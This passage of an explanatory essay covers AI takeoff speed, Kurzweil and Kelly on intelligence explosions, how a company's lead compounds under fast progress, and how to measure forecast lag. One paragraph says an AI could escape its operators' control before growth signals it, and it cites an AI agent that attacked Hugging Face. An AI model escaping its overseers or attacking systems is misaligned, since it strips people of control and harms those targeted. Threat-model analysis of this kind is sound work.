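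Human evolution suggests that small changes can also cross a threshold. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information separate people from their primate ancestors. These changes, which include a larger skull and a more useful thumb, were enough to make technology possible. A small improvement in AI might have an equally large effect. Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden takeoff, but a weak one. He says evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

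Kelly doubts that people are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion, which would require them to build a mind that can build a still better one. Kelly calls that ability an assumption. A mind might be able to build only its equal, or it might build a better mind that could not improve on itself in turn. AI's growing share of AI research makes the assumption more plausible than it was in 2006, though people still choose most of the research directions.

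### What speed decides

On the sudden path in the earlier table, output in 2039 is only 43% above its 2027 level. Voters and officials would have seen twelve years of ordinary growth, followed by six doublings in six years. On the 30% path, they would have had more than a decade of obvious change in which to try laws, see which failed and replace them. Davidson's three-year transition from a fifth of jobs to all of them would fit inside a single term of many parliaments.

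A lead also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable, and whoever controls that company may be able to impose terms on everyone else. A six-month lead would hardly matter at the pace of change Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

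Two worlds could have the same output and machines in 2045, but with power spread among many countries in one and held by a single company in the other. This is a strong reason not to treat gradual and sudden routes as equivalent.

Economic growth may also be a poor warning sign of dangerous AI. An AI does not need to double world output before it can escape its operators' control, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face did so while the economy was growing at its usual rate. Extra time also helps only if people use it. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is dangerous partly because no step in it is alarming enough to make anybody stop.

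### Measuring a lag without an event

Even if no single event marks the singularity, a forecast of it can still be late. The lag is then the number of years between when a curve was predicted to cross a chosen level and when it does.

Suppose a forecaster expects output to grow by 30% a year from 2027, but it grows by only 10%. Output doubles nearly five years late, reaches ten times its starting level about 15 years late, and reaches a hundred times that level about 31 years late. The lag is proportional, with a k of 2.75, because each level takes 2.75 times as long to reach as forecast. A critic who picks the hundredfold level and a defender who picks the first doubling will report very different lags for the same forecast, so the forecaster has to name the level in advance.

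The forecaster also has to specify what is being measured. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had nearly tripled their commits while their releases had risen by less than a third. A prediction that AI would double programmers' output would have come true for commits but not for releases.

Disagreement about what level of output counts as the singularity affects the date less when growth is fast. Doubling that level delays the date by 23 years at 3% annual growth, seven years at 10%, and one year if output doubles annually. A gradual process can therefore be dated almost as precisely as a sudden event if it is fast enough.

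The merger has to meet two thresholds, one for the device's capacity and one for the number of people who use it. One volunteer with a ten-million-channel device would meet the first. Kurzweil writes of people in general extending their minds, so meeting the second would require a large share of the population to have the device. That could take another generation of surgery after the first volunteer.
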